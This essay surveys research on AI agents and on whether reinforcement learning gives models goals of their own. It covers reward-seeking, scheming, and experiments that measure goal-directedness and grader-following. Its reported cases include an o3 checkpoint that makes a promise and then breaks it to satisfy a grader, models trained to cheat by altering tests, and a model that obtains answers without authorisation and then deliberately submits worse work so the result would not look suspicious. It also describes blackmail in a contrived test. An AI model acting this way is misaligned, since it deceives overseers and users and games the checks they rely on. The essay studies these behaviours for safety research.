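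In medical research, for instance, people could divide the work of curing cancer among several systems instead of giving it all to a single agent. Some systems could propose experiments, and others could model cells, review the proposals or predict what patients and regulators would object to. People would decide which projects to fund. Engineers could test each system separately and have rival systems check its work. Drexler also expects developers to train each system hard for its own task, which would penalise effort spent on anything else, including planning to take over the world.

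He answers the claim that agents learn better with the example of self-driving cars. Each car acts, but the manufacturer pools the experience of the whole fleet, trains a new version centrally and tests it before release. A fleet of N cars gathers experience N times as fast as one car and spreads the cost of training over N vehicles. A car that learned only from its own driving couldn't compete. On this view, developers use the experience agents gather by acting to improve the next version, so no individual agent has to keep learning or pursue goals beyond its current task.

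Drexler also limits the economic argument to decisions where speed matters. He agrees that competition will push people to let AI control missiles and financial trades. But in strategy, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options to people. The United States spent decades planning and revising a nuclear strategy that allows for a very fast response. A business could likewise take a week to choose a plan that its software then carries out in seconds.

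Drexler expects many services to be agents, and his claim is only about self-improving agents with broad goals of their own. He also thinks that people will probably build such agents unless someone actively prevents it, since many want to and AI services would make it easier.

An example from Carlsmith shows the limits of dividing the work among separate systems. To automate a chief executive's planning, a company might use one system to generate plans, another to predict their effect on earnings, a third to predict whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth to split them into tasks. Together these systems work to maximise lawful profits, although none of them has that goal on its own. People can work between the systems, which is an advantage for safety, but they also slow the process down, so the company has a reason to remove them.

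### Whether teams of agents support Drexler or Gwern

Today's teams of agents are organised much like Drexler's services. Each subagent gets a limited job, the developer trains the agents centrally, and they don't rewrite themselves as they work.

The parts are much less specialised than Drexler expected. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 leading agents, nearly all of which relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The same general model can write a plan, carry it out and review the result, with a different prompt each time. This weakens one of Drexler's safety arguments, which depends on checks by independent systems, because copies of one model may well miss the same mistakes.

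So far, Gwern has been right that customers want systems that act. Drexler has been right that companies can supply them as limited services that learn centrally, though he underestimated how far one general model could replace specialised parts. His prediction about strategy is still open. People still choose the goals of these teams, but few AI systems yet give strategic advice good enough to tempt them to hand over that decision.

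### How people use agents in practice

Interest in agents is broad, but heavy use is concentrated in software. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. An experiment may be a single pilot project, and the researchers warn that such reports are prone to hype. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has better evidence, from about a million actions that customers' systems took using Claude. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, and no other field made up more than a few percent. According to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

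The claim that many valuable tasks suit agents is much better supported for programming than for the rest of the economy. Programmers can usually run tests to find a bad change and then undo it, so mistakes do little harm.

As people gain experience with agents, they more often let them run without manual approval. In Anthropic's February study, new Claude Code users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so many of them were probably still watching. Across customers' systems, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where approving each step takes longer. Claude classified these actions without access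 to any checks that customers made elsewhere.

The amount of checking also depends on the product. Staufer and colleagues placed chat assistants mostly at the lower three levels of Feng and colleagues' five-level autonomy scale, and browser agents at the top two. Business agents were often at level one or two during setup, then ran at levels three to five, starting work when an email arrived or a record changed. Several browser agents asked for approval only at risky steps such as logging in or paying. Four of the 30 products in the index had no documented way to stop them. The index can't show what share of AI products are agents, because it included only products that met a minimum level of autonomy.

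Buyers would struggle to fill in the cost table above for most of these products. Developers had published nothing for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries that the researchers looked for, and only four agents had safety reports covering the agent itself as well as the underlying model.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code so that most individual and small-team users are no longer asked to approve each action. A separate program now reviews the actions and blocks those that look harmful. Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command "becomes the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, which is almost exactly Gwern's argument. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but the high rate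 suggests that some users were approving out of habit.

Business customers who adopted the new setting submitted about 25% more code changes. This is only weak evidence of a competitive advantage, since the teams that switched may already have been more productive, and more changes don't necessarily add more value. What replaces the human reviewer is also the kind of narrow checking service that Drexler described. It removes much of the delay that puts tools at a disadvantage, while still checking each action.

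## Whether reinforcement learning gives models goals of their own

Developers train agents to finish the tasks that people give them. Some researchers expect this training to leave a model with goals of its own as well, meaning aims that it would pursue across many situations, whatever its prompt asked for. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, set out how this could happen with methods close to those now in use. Ajeya Cotra argued along similar lines the same year in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Their shared reasoning comes down to four premises:

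1. Developers train models on long tasks and score the outcome.
2. On such tasks, planning towards an outcome raises the score.
3. Training reinforces one general aim that works across many tasks more than it reinforces many narrow habits.
4. The model keeps that aim in situations that its training did not cover.

If all four premises are true, training produces a goal-directed system whose aim persists beyond any one task. The premises don't specify that aim, which could be exactly the one the developers intended.

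### What the model might be aiming at

Suppose a company trains a health-coaching agent and calculates its reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The example comes from a discussion beneath *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay that models how reward-seeking might arise in training. The agent might try to make the user healthier, as intended. It might be reward-seeking, meaning that it tries to get a high score by any means. Or it might have some other long-term goal, such as high step counts for their own sake. These aims would lead to different behaviour only in some situations.

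| Situation | Aim: the user's health | Aim: the reward | Aim: as many steps as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary training episode | Gives good advice | Gives good advice | Gives good advice |
| The agent can edit the step log unnoticed | Leaves the log alone | Adds steps to the log | Leaves the log alone |
| The user sprains an ankle | Advises rest | Advises whatever scores best | Urges the user to keep walking |
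| The developers plan to retrain the agent | Cooperates | Cooperates if that scores well | Has a reason to resist |

In ordinary episodes all three agents earn the same reward, so training reinforces them equally. Developers can separate them only by including situations where they would act differently and scoring their actions correctly.

An obvious source of stray goals like the one about steps is the reward function. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Walking is a means to health, but the coach's reward depends on it directly. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a model could also form goals about the feedback process itself, or about some feature of its environments that happened to accompany high scores.

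Reward-seeking can also be a temporary means to another goal. If the step-loving agent knew that a low score would lead the developers to change its aim, it would have a reason to score well until training ended. Safety researchers call this deceptive alignment, or scheming. It is much more worrying than plain reward-seeking because the good behaviour would stop once the agent no longer needed it. Reward-seeking for its own sake might be harmless outside training. *Physics of RL* allows that such a model could consider what a good grader would reward and do that.

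### Premise 1: training scores outcomes

DeepSeek's GRPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy-gradient methods. After each episode, the simplest of them changes the model's weights by

Δθ = η · (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here θ stands for the weights, η for a small step size and R for the episode's score. The baseline b is a typical score, such as GRPO's group average. The last part takes each action aₜ that the model took after the history hₜ, finds the direction of weight change that makes that action more likely, and adds up these directions. As in GRPO, a score below the baseline moves the weights in the opposite direction.

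Suppose a model begins 10% of its attempts by writing a plan, and one of those attempts scores 1, which is 0.75 above the average of 0.25. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the choice depends on a single weight, the log-odds of planning. The direction term is then 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. With a step size of 0.5, the log-odds rise by 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.34, and the chance of planning goes from 10% to 13.5%.

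Because every action in the episode gets the same multiplier, R − b, the algorithm can solve the credit-assignment problem only by averaging over many episodes. If p is the chance that the model chooses A over B, the average push towards A, before multiplying by the step size, is

p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

where r_A and r_B are the average scores that follow each choice. An agent might open a help page in half its attempts. If the page makes no difference to the score, the pushes for and against opening it cancel out over time. If it raises the success rate from 20% to 30%, the average push is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025. With the baseline at 0.25, a single attempt pushes by 0.125 or 0.375 in one direction or the other, so the useful signal is faint. On very long tasks, training may reinforce a good deal of accidental behaviour before the averages settle.

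The score appears in this formula, but it need not be part of the model's input. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the best-known objection to the idea that RL makes reward a model's goal, starts from this point. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward. The health coach would fit this definition if it reliably chose faking the log over getting the user to exercise. Policy-gradient training can only reinforce what a model actually does, so it can't reinforce editing the log if the coach never tries it. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the score, and those computations may have concerned sleep and exercise, not the score.

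Turner's claim covers methods that adjust behaviour directly from scores. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports Gwern Branwen's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of other RL algorithms. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go, searches for the moves most likely to win, so the result it was scored on in training also guides its play. Branwen is right about such systems, but developers train most language models with policy-gradient methods, to which Turner's claim applies.

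A stronger reply is that language models can think of gaming a grader without stumbling on the idea during RL, because pretraining text contains a lot of discussion of graders, tests and reward functions. *Physics of RL* mentions that such reasoning has already appeared in training without anyone prompting it. Once a model tries gaming the grader and scores well, the same update that Turner describes will reinforce it.

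Turner's argument therefore shows that RL does not automatically produce reward-seeking, though it still could. Turner has since distinguished reward-seeking from reward hacking, in which an agent finds a solution the developers did not intend, such as hard-coding the expected answers into a program. A model could do that from habit, so cheating on a test does not by itself show that the model cares about its score.

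### Premise 2: planning raises the score

Long tasks can go wrong in too many ways for a model to memorise a response to each. If each of 20 steps can have three results, there are about 3.5 billion possible histories. An agent that can work out its next step from the outcome it is trying to reach will cope with far more of them than one that repeats fixed sequences.

Training can produce planning without anyone building it in. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained simple recurrent networks to survive in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape where an agent has to explore and remember where it found food. The networks had no planning module, but they developed orderly ways of exploring, a memory of the food patches and an implicit form of planning. The researchers could detect this only with analysis tools from neuroscience. The result is evidence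 that training on scores can produce planning, but it is weaker evidence that language models plan in the same way, because these were small networks in a game.

Simple habits can also accomplish a lot. For example, opening the file named in an error message is useful in many different situations and doesn't require a model to represent the final goal. Even a system that plans well doesn't need a goal of its own, because a coding agent can get its goal from the prompt, much as a navigation app gets its destination from the driver.

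Preference training on single replies rewards planning much less than training on finished tasks does. Suppose a user asks an agent for "a report on the spring sales" without giving a year. Asking which year would probably lead to a better report, but a rater who sees only the first reply may well prefer a confident guess. If the score is based on the finished report, training can reward the agent for asking.

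Preference training and training on long tasks encourage different aims. Preference training uses one reward model across an enormous variety of prompts, so writing what raters like earns a high score on nearly all of them. Nothing that happens after the reply affects the score, so a model trained only this way might flatter its users, but training would give it no reason to influence what they do afterwards. Training on long tasks rewards changes to a repository or a database, and useful steps along the way, such as getting access to a file or recovering from an interruption. It also gives the agent more chances to interfere with whatever produces the score. Some researchers propose keeping episodes short for these reasons.

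Nothing that happens after a training episode ends counts towards its reward, however long the episode is. Training on three-day tasks directly rewards planning over three days. A goal for the next three years would have to come from how the model generalizes from its training, or from something already in the model before that training.

### Premise 3: a general aim beats many habits

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model in N environments, each equally likely to come up. A narrow habit earns a reward of 1.0 in one environment and nothing in the others, while a general strategy earns 0.8 in every environment. Averaged over training steps, the habit gets reinforcement of 1/N and the strategy gets 0.8. The habit gets more reinforcement than the strategy if there is only one environment, but less if there are two (0.5 versus 0.8). With 100 environments, the strategy gets 80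 times as much as the habit.

But this comparison understates the reward from habits, because a model can learn a different habit for each environment. Within each environment, the local habit gets a reward of 1.0 and the general strategy gets 0.8, so the average update towards the strategy is p(1 − p)(0.8 − 1.0), which is negative however many environments there are. A model that had already perfected all N habits would gradually lose the general strategy.

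Varied environments favor the strategy only because habits take practice to learn. Suppose a habit earns a reward of n/(n + 100) after n episodes in its environment, the strategy earns 0.8 from the start, and the developer can run 10,000 episodes in total.

| Number of environments | Episodes in each | What each habit earns | What the strategy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
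| 25 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

With 100,000 episodes, the break-even point would move from 25 environments to 250. The more episodes there are per environment, the more training favours habits over the general strategy.

Research on real models points the same way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij wrote with colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, predicts that more varied training at fixed compute favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The toy case has only one of these pressures, the difference in average score, and its numbers are invented. The researchers tested their framework on several training pipelines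 and models, so it has much better support than the toy case, but measuring the pressures is not enough to predict which trait will become most common in a given company's training.

*Physics of RL* fills in some of the steps between the two. It assumes that each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about the reward or doesn't, and that the model has a separate skill level for each approach, which improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. In a single environment, reward-seeking can prevail over local habits because the model starts out better at it and the habits don't catch up in time, or because the two start out level and reward-seeking improves faster. With many environments, both the inclination to think about reward and the skill of acting on it can spread from one to another, which has the same effect as faster learning.

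The essay's simulations also show that enough additional environments can make reasoning about reward dominant even if the starting model rarely does it. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability of such reasoning multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor. The result held when the environments differed from one another, assuming that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. The essay calls some features of its simulation model unrealistic, such as the rule that getting better at doing a task directly never helps the reward-seeking approach, and proposes testing the simulation model by fine-tuning language models to have known differences in skill.

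A strategy's starting probability, p, matters because training amplifies what is already common. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 250 times smaller at p = 0.001. A rare strategy therefore grows slowly at first even if it is much better, and a common one can improve with practice in the meantime. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, calls this a rich-get-richer effect and uses it to argue that a model's character before heavy RL deserves more attention.

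Some evidence also suggests that training discards specialised methods even when they work. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the conditions under which a correct solution becomes less likely during RL with verifiable rewards. If a strategy is hard and specific to one field, the training pressure towards it can fall below a threshold, and the model then shifts towards easier strategies that apply more widely. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* finds that each reasoning pattern's success rate stays fairly stable during training, while the mix of patterns changes. Both results are consistent with training selecting among strategies the model already has. But these strategies are ways of solving problems, such as brute computation, rather than goals.

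This is the weakest point of the argument from training. One reader of *Physics of RL* observed that arithmetic probably transfers very well between environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Checking one's work and retrying after a failure also transfer well. A model could therefore become general by collecting general skills. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) takes as its basic unit the cognitive pattern, a computation that a particular context sets off. Betley borrows Turner's example of a robot that grabs trash whenever its trash detector fires. On this view, a trained model is a bundle of such patterns, and each gains or loses influence separately.

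If something must coordinate these skills over a long job, it could simply be a disposition to do what the prompt asks. That disposition applies in every environment, scores well in most of them, and is close to what developers intend. The case for a misaligned aim then depends on how often a different aim scores better. If cheating is possible in 2% of episodes and scores 1.0 where honest work scores 0.5, reward-seeking has an average advantage of only 0.01, minus any reward lost by thinking about the grader. That small advantage would still add up over a long training run, so the quality of the graders matters a great deal. Experimental results so far conflict on whether reward-seeking grows during RL. For instance, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such growth in the open model Olmo 3.

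### Premise 4: the aim carries over to new situations

An aim that is rewarded in training might not carry over to situations unlike training. In *Puria's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, Puria (2026) notes that current score-seeking models tend to follow automatic graders to the letter without working out what the task was for. The same models behave very differently depending on who they believe is judging them. Puria suggests that this may be why the habit has not fully spread to work that people judge.

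If so, removing general information about graders from the training text could backfire. A developer might do this hoping that models would think less about their scores. Following the letter of the task would still earn high rewards, but the model might no longer connect this behaviour with automatic graders, and might start treating people the same way. Puria offers this only as a possible scenario, to show how hard it is to predict the effects of such changes.

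Developers can also try to influence which motive a successful action reinforces. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that exploiting flaws in a test is acceptable there. They hope that when the model does so, training reinforces following instructions without strengthening any tendency to cheat. Puria warns that this training might still reinforce reward-seeking and only tie it to the features of the training environments. The policy-gradient formula doesn't rule this out, because it makes a rewarded action more likely without specifying why the model took it.

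A different objection is that the aim may not come from RL at all. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, described a pretrained model as simulating characters, such as when it continues a villain's speech. Anthropic has since developed a related account, the persona selection model, in which later training mainly narrows down what sort of character the assistant is. For example, rewarding an agent for reporting its own bugs might make it behave more like a conscientious engineer in general, and therefore be more candid in medical conversations, even if no training episode covered them.

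On the persona view, training also carries over to new situations, perhaps more widely than on rival accounts, but what carries over is a character rather than just a goal. A conscientious engineer, for example, has goals and also scruples about how to reach them. The danger is that training could select the wrong character. If graders often reward cheating, the model might take on the character of someone who cheats, and behave dishonestly in unrelated work.

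*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that the idea of training as a choice among human-like characters describes weak RL better than strong RL. Under enough training pressure, a model's written reasoning can become harder to read and less faithful to how it reaches its answers. If training only chose among human-like characters, the reasoning should stay roughly human-like. The essay concludes that strong RL optimises for whatever gets reward, whether or not any such character would do it. The evidence is suggestive, but strange reasoning could also serve an ordinary goal, as a person's private shorthand does.

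Models acquire other traits before RL starts. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that, after pretraining, developers had trained only on example responses, without RL. It sometimes got the date wrong, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Engels and Nanda traced both traits largely to the model that had written the examples. Removing small sets of prompts did not help, but having a different model write the responses to them did. A bad tendency in a finished agent therefore does not by itself show that RL created it.

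### Amodei's doubts and Byrnes's reply

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, draws on the persona view to question the more pessimistic forecasts. The essay, published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026), counts unpredictable or misaligned goals among the main dangers of powerful AI. But Amodei objects to treating a tidy theoretical argument as proof that training must produce a power-seeking system. He writes that the argument rests on an unstated assumption that a model has one narrow goal and judges every action only by how well it serves that goal.

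According to Amodei, Anthropic's research has found that models are psychologically complex, taking on a wide range of human-like motives in pretraining, and that later training mostly selects among these. Developers can also train how a model goes about a task, so the premise that training scores only outcomes does not always hold. Amodei does not think this makes models safe. He worries, for example, that one might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction or take a moral idea to a terrible extreme. He expects failures to be varied and hard to predict, and thinks developers can find and correct many of them.

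Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, reaches a far bleaker conclusion in his early 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The essay does not mention Amodei, but it addresses the same evidence. Byrnes argues that success at something very difficult needs an explanation, because an AI that founds and runs innovative companies for years, or invents new fields of science, cannot be choosing its actions at random. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates people who know what to do, or it searches for actions that lead to the future it prefers, which he calls consequentialism.

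Byrnes agrees that current language models are not ruthless, and attributes this to imitation. He thinks nearly all their ability comes from pretraining, which is true only if RL adds little. In his view, consequentialist systems are different because they search for whatever works, and that search will find harmful methods as readily as decent ones. Such a system, if told not to lie, learns to avoid getting caught, and if told to keep someone happy, it plans to drug them. Programmers who worked with RL before language models became dominant regularly saw this kind of behaviour. Byrnes says that humans avoid it because evolution gave them social instincts, and that nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent.

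Byrnes predicts that if language models go on relying mainly on imitation, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and some other kind of AI will reach superintelligence instead. If someone does get language models that far, he thinks it will be by giving them the full power of consequentialism. He expects a new kind of AI, but thinks the superintelligence would be ruthless by default in both cases.

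In the comments, Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment about whether millions of language models, left in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, would invent new sciences as humanity has. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that they would have to select ideas by whether they work, or errors would pile up, and that over the centuries this selection would replace whatever the models had learned from people. One commenter replied that human inventors also judge ideas by results and remain mostly decent, so a model that imitated people well enough might do the same. Byrnes doubts that models can imitate how people keep learning over months and years.

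The two men disagree less about today's models than about what happens to human-like motives as training relies more on results. The formula for the best possible model under RLHF combines imitation and consequentialism, which Byrnes treats as alternatives, because it reweights an imitator's responses by their reward. With β at 0.5, an extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by only about 7.4, so behaviour that was very unlikely in the imitator usually stays unlikely. With β at 0.05, the factor is nearly 500 million, and the reward overrides almost any human tendency that conflicts with it.

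Amodei's account is more convincing for models near the first setting, and Byrnes's for models near the second. Real training doesn't reach this theoretical optimum, and companies publish too little to show where their latest agents lie between the two. Even a model near the second setting would be only as ruthless as its reward allowed. If graders reliably marked down deception and harm, training would discourage both, but Byrnes expects a capable enough system to learn to avoid detection instead. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists both parts of this dispute among its central research questions: whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail.

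## What tests and incidents show about goals in current models

Researchers can't yet test a superintelligent system, but they can measure how fully current models pursue the goals in their prompts and what the models do when those goals conflict with what their grader rewards. So far, most models have put less than full effort into assigned goals, and at least one training run made a model more responsive to its grader.

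### How fully models pursue an assigned goal

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness more narrowly than usual, as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal. Their score is

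GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average performance, R₀ is the performance of an agent that acts at random, and R* is what the model would achieve if it fully used the skills it shows on separate parts of the task. A clumsy model that does its best scores 1. A model that does no better than chance scores 0, however skilled it is.

The researchers had each model stack simulated blocks by typing commands. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm tall, and one task was to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The model could measure a block as often as it liked. Each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so averaging four readings would halve the typical error. To estimate R*, the researchers first asked the model only to find the height of a single block, and recorded how far off its answer was. They then simulated 10,000 towers,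 each time choosing the two blocks that would look tallest given errors of that size.

With four blocks, for example, a random pair adds up to 15 cm on average and the best pair to 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.35 cm. Its score is (16.35 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.75, so it made only three quarters of the improvement over chance that its measuring skill allowed.

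Other tasks asked for two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, a fifth of the model's actions went wrong at random, and a fifth of the updates it received contained an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The last task combined all of this with measuring.

The team tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. Most fell short of a full score, especially when they had to measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that they may have been making a full effort. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the blocks' heights was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, although no block was that tall.

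Longer prompts didn't explain the drop. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about each model. Encouragement had only a modest effect. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved but stayed well short of what its skills allowed. Its towers got worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter.

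These results come from one toy environment, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those often made up the environment's replies. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained some of these models to keep their answers short, which would discourage them from measuring a block ten times. A low score could therefore mean a model pursues goals weakly, or that it has another goal competing with the assigned one.

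*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested one agent by changing its surroundings. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally hard, and with tasks that required reaching an intermediate goal first. But irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its behaviour. A strongly goal-directed system would ignore such features, so this agent was fairly loosely goal-directed.

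Short tasks are also a poor test of whether a goal lasts. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They warn that the drift can be gradual and show up only in small differences in behaviour.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is harder to measure than effort, because an honest model and a reward-seeking one behave the same way as long as the grader rewards honesty. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell them apart. They changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too. "Belief" here means information from training that the model acts on.

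Capable models can recognise a test when the prompt describes the grader, which is the obvious method. One model in the study reasoned that it should follow the user's preference because graders would reward that. Another, GPT-5.5, treated the conflict between user and grader as a trap and sided with the user. Neither response shows what the model would do if it didn't suspect a test.

Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough either. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so they must have taken some of those actions without writing any reasoning about graders.

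The researchers instead used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat a false claim as true. One set of documents might describe a world where OpenAI's automatic grader rewards double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership insists on single ones. A second set swaps the preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set, about 20 million tokens per copy, and compared the code the copies wrote. The documents described only what each party wanted. If they had also described AI models obeying the grader, the copies could have imitated those models.

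Each set of documents needs to describe two parties with opposite preferences. In early trials the documents described only one party, and behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party it was. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A direct conflict between the parties rules out that inference.

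The size of the effect is

gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = ln[R / (1 − R)]

R₁ is how often the model uses a style when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it, and R₂ is how often it uses that style when the preferences are reversed. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where rates have little room to change, so a rise from 90% to 99% counts as much as a rise from 50% to about 92%.

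For the main tests, the researchers chose three matters of coding style with no right answer: which quotation marks to use, which of two ways to build a list and which of two ways to handle errors. They tested conflicts between the grader and users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and the grader and an invented European law. The law was a control, because a coding model has little reason to prioritize it. They also tested conflicts among users, the leadership and the law.

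### What changed during o3's training

The team applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3, all from a training run that used RL to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the grader's influence grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between users, leadership and European law changed much less. This suggests the rise wasn't simply due to the later checkpoint being better at absorbing new documents, since that should have widened all the gaps. The researchers checked several other explanations, including longer reasoning, and none accounted for the rise.

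The trend was strong on short Python problems and on a test about keeping promises. It was weaker and less consistent on coding tasks with a moral dilemma and on programming exercises in a realistic agent environment. The result in the agent environment leaves some doubt about how far the trend extends to agents doing real work, though the models may just have recalled the documents less often in that environment.

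The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty instead of coding style. In the promise test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain editing tool that it needs to finish the job. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and leaders who demand honesty. The other set described the reverse.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
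|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise nearly as often before this fine-tuning as in the 87% condition. Documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task therefore changed little, while documents about one that rewards honesty made the model keep its word. In one transcript, the model recalled that the leadership would count a broken promise as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run tests that an honest answer would fail, and decided to make the promise and break it. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences.

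Under the prediction-based definition of goal-directedness, this is fairly good evidence that pleasing the grader had become one of the late checkpoint's goals. The method can't show whether the checkpoint sought approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, because the checkpoint would follow the grader in either case.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights: one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exceptions involved the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and the extra training may not have fully overcome this.

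A better check used models that the researchers had not trained themselves. The safety group Redwood Research had used RL on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and two models learned to cheat by altering the tests. On the list-building style, gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. Kimi K2.5's rose only from 2 to 15.

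These results bear on whether training reinforces general aims or narrow habits. Learning only to alter tests would give a model no reason to follow its grader's preferences about lists. In gpt-oss-120b, at least, learning one way to cheat came with a much broader tendency to please the grader. Kimi K2.5 changed only a little, which fits Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the training less deeply but also shows that the breadth of the effect varies between models.

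The o3 result comes from a single training run, and OpenAI's later safety training might have changed these tendencies. The result also conflicts with the test of Olmo 3, in which RL produced no growth in reward-seeking. When a model shows no gap, however, the method can't distinguish between a lack of reward-seeking and a failure to absorb the documents well enough to act on them. Differences in how convincing the documents were could also favour one party overall, but they can't explain why the gap grew, because every checkpoint trained on the same documents.

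### Signs that models track graders and training

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system cards, which report related signs inside newer models. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic monitored the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The company found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the RL episodes it sampled, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

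Claude Fable 5's activations differed between environments that were easy to exploit and ones that were not, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so the representation was affecting its behavior. But awareness of a grader is weaker evidence about a model's goals than siding with one, because a model can represent how it will be graded and still have the goal of doing the task well.

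In one case, Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This case is harder to explain innocently, because a simple wish to do the task well wouldn't lead the model to make its work worse. The behaviour makes sense if the model expected someone to judge the result.

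Reward-seeking concerns the current episode, but GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally considered what would happen afterwards. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reading transcripts from standard tests (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, 2026). In some of them, the model reasoned that a harmful action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted it to, and the test environments did not mention training or future models.

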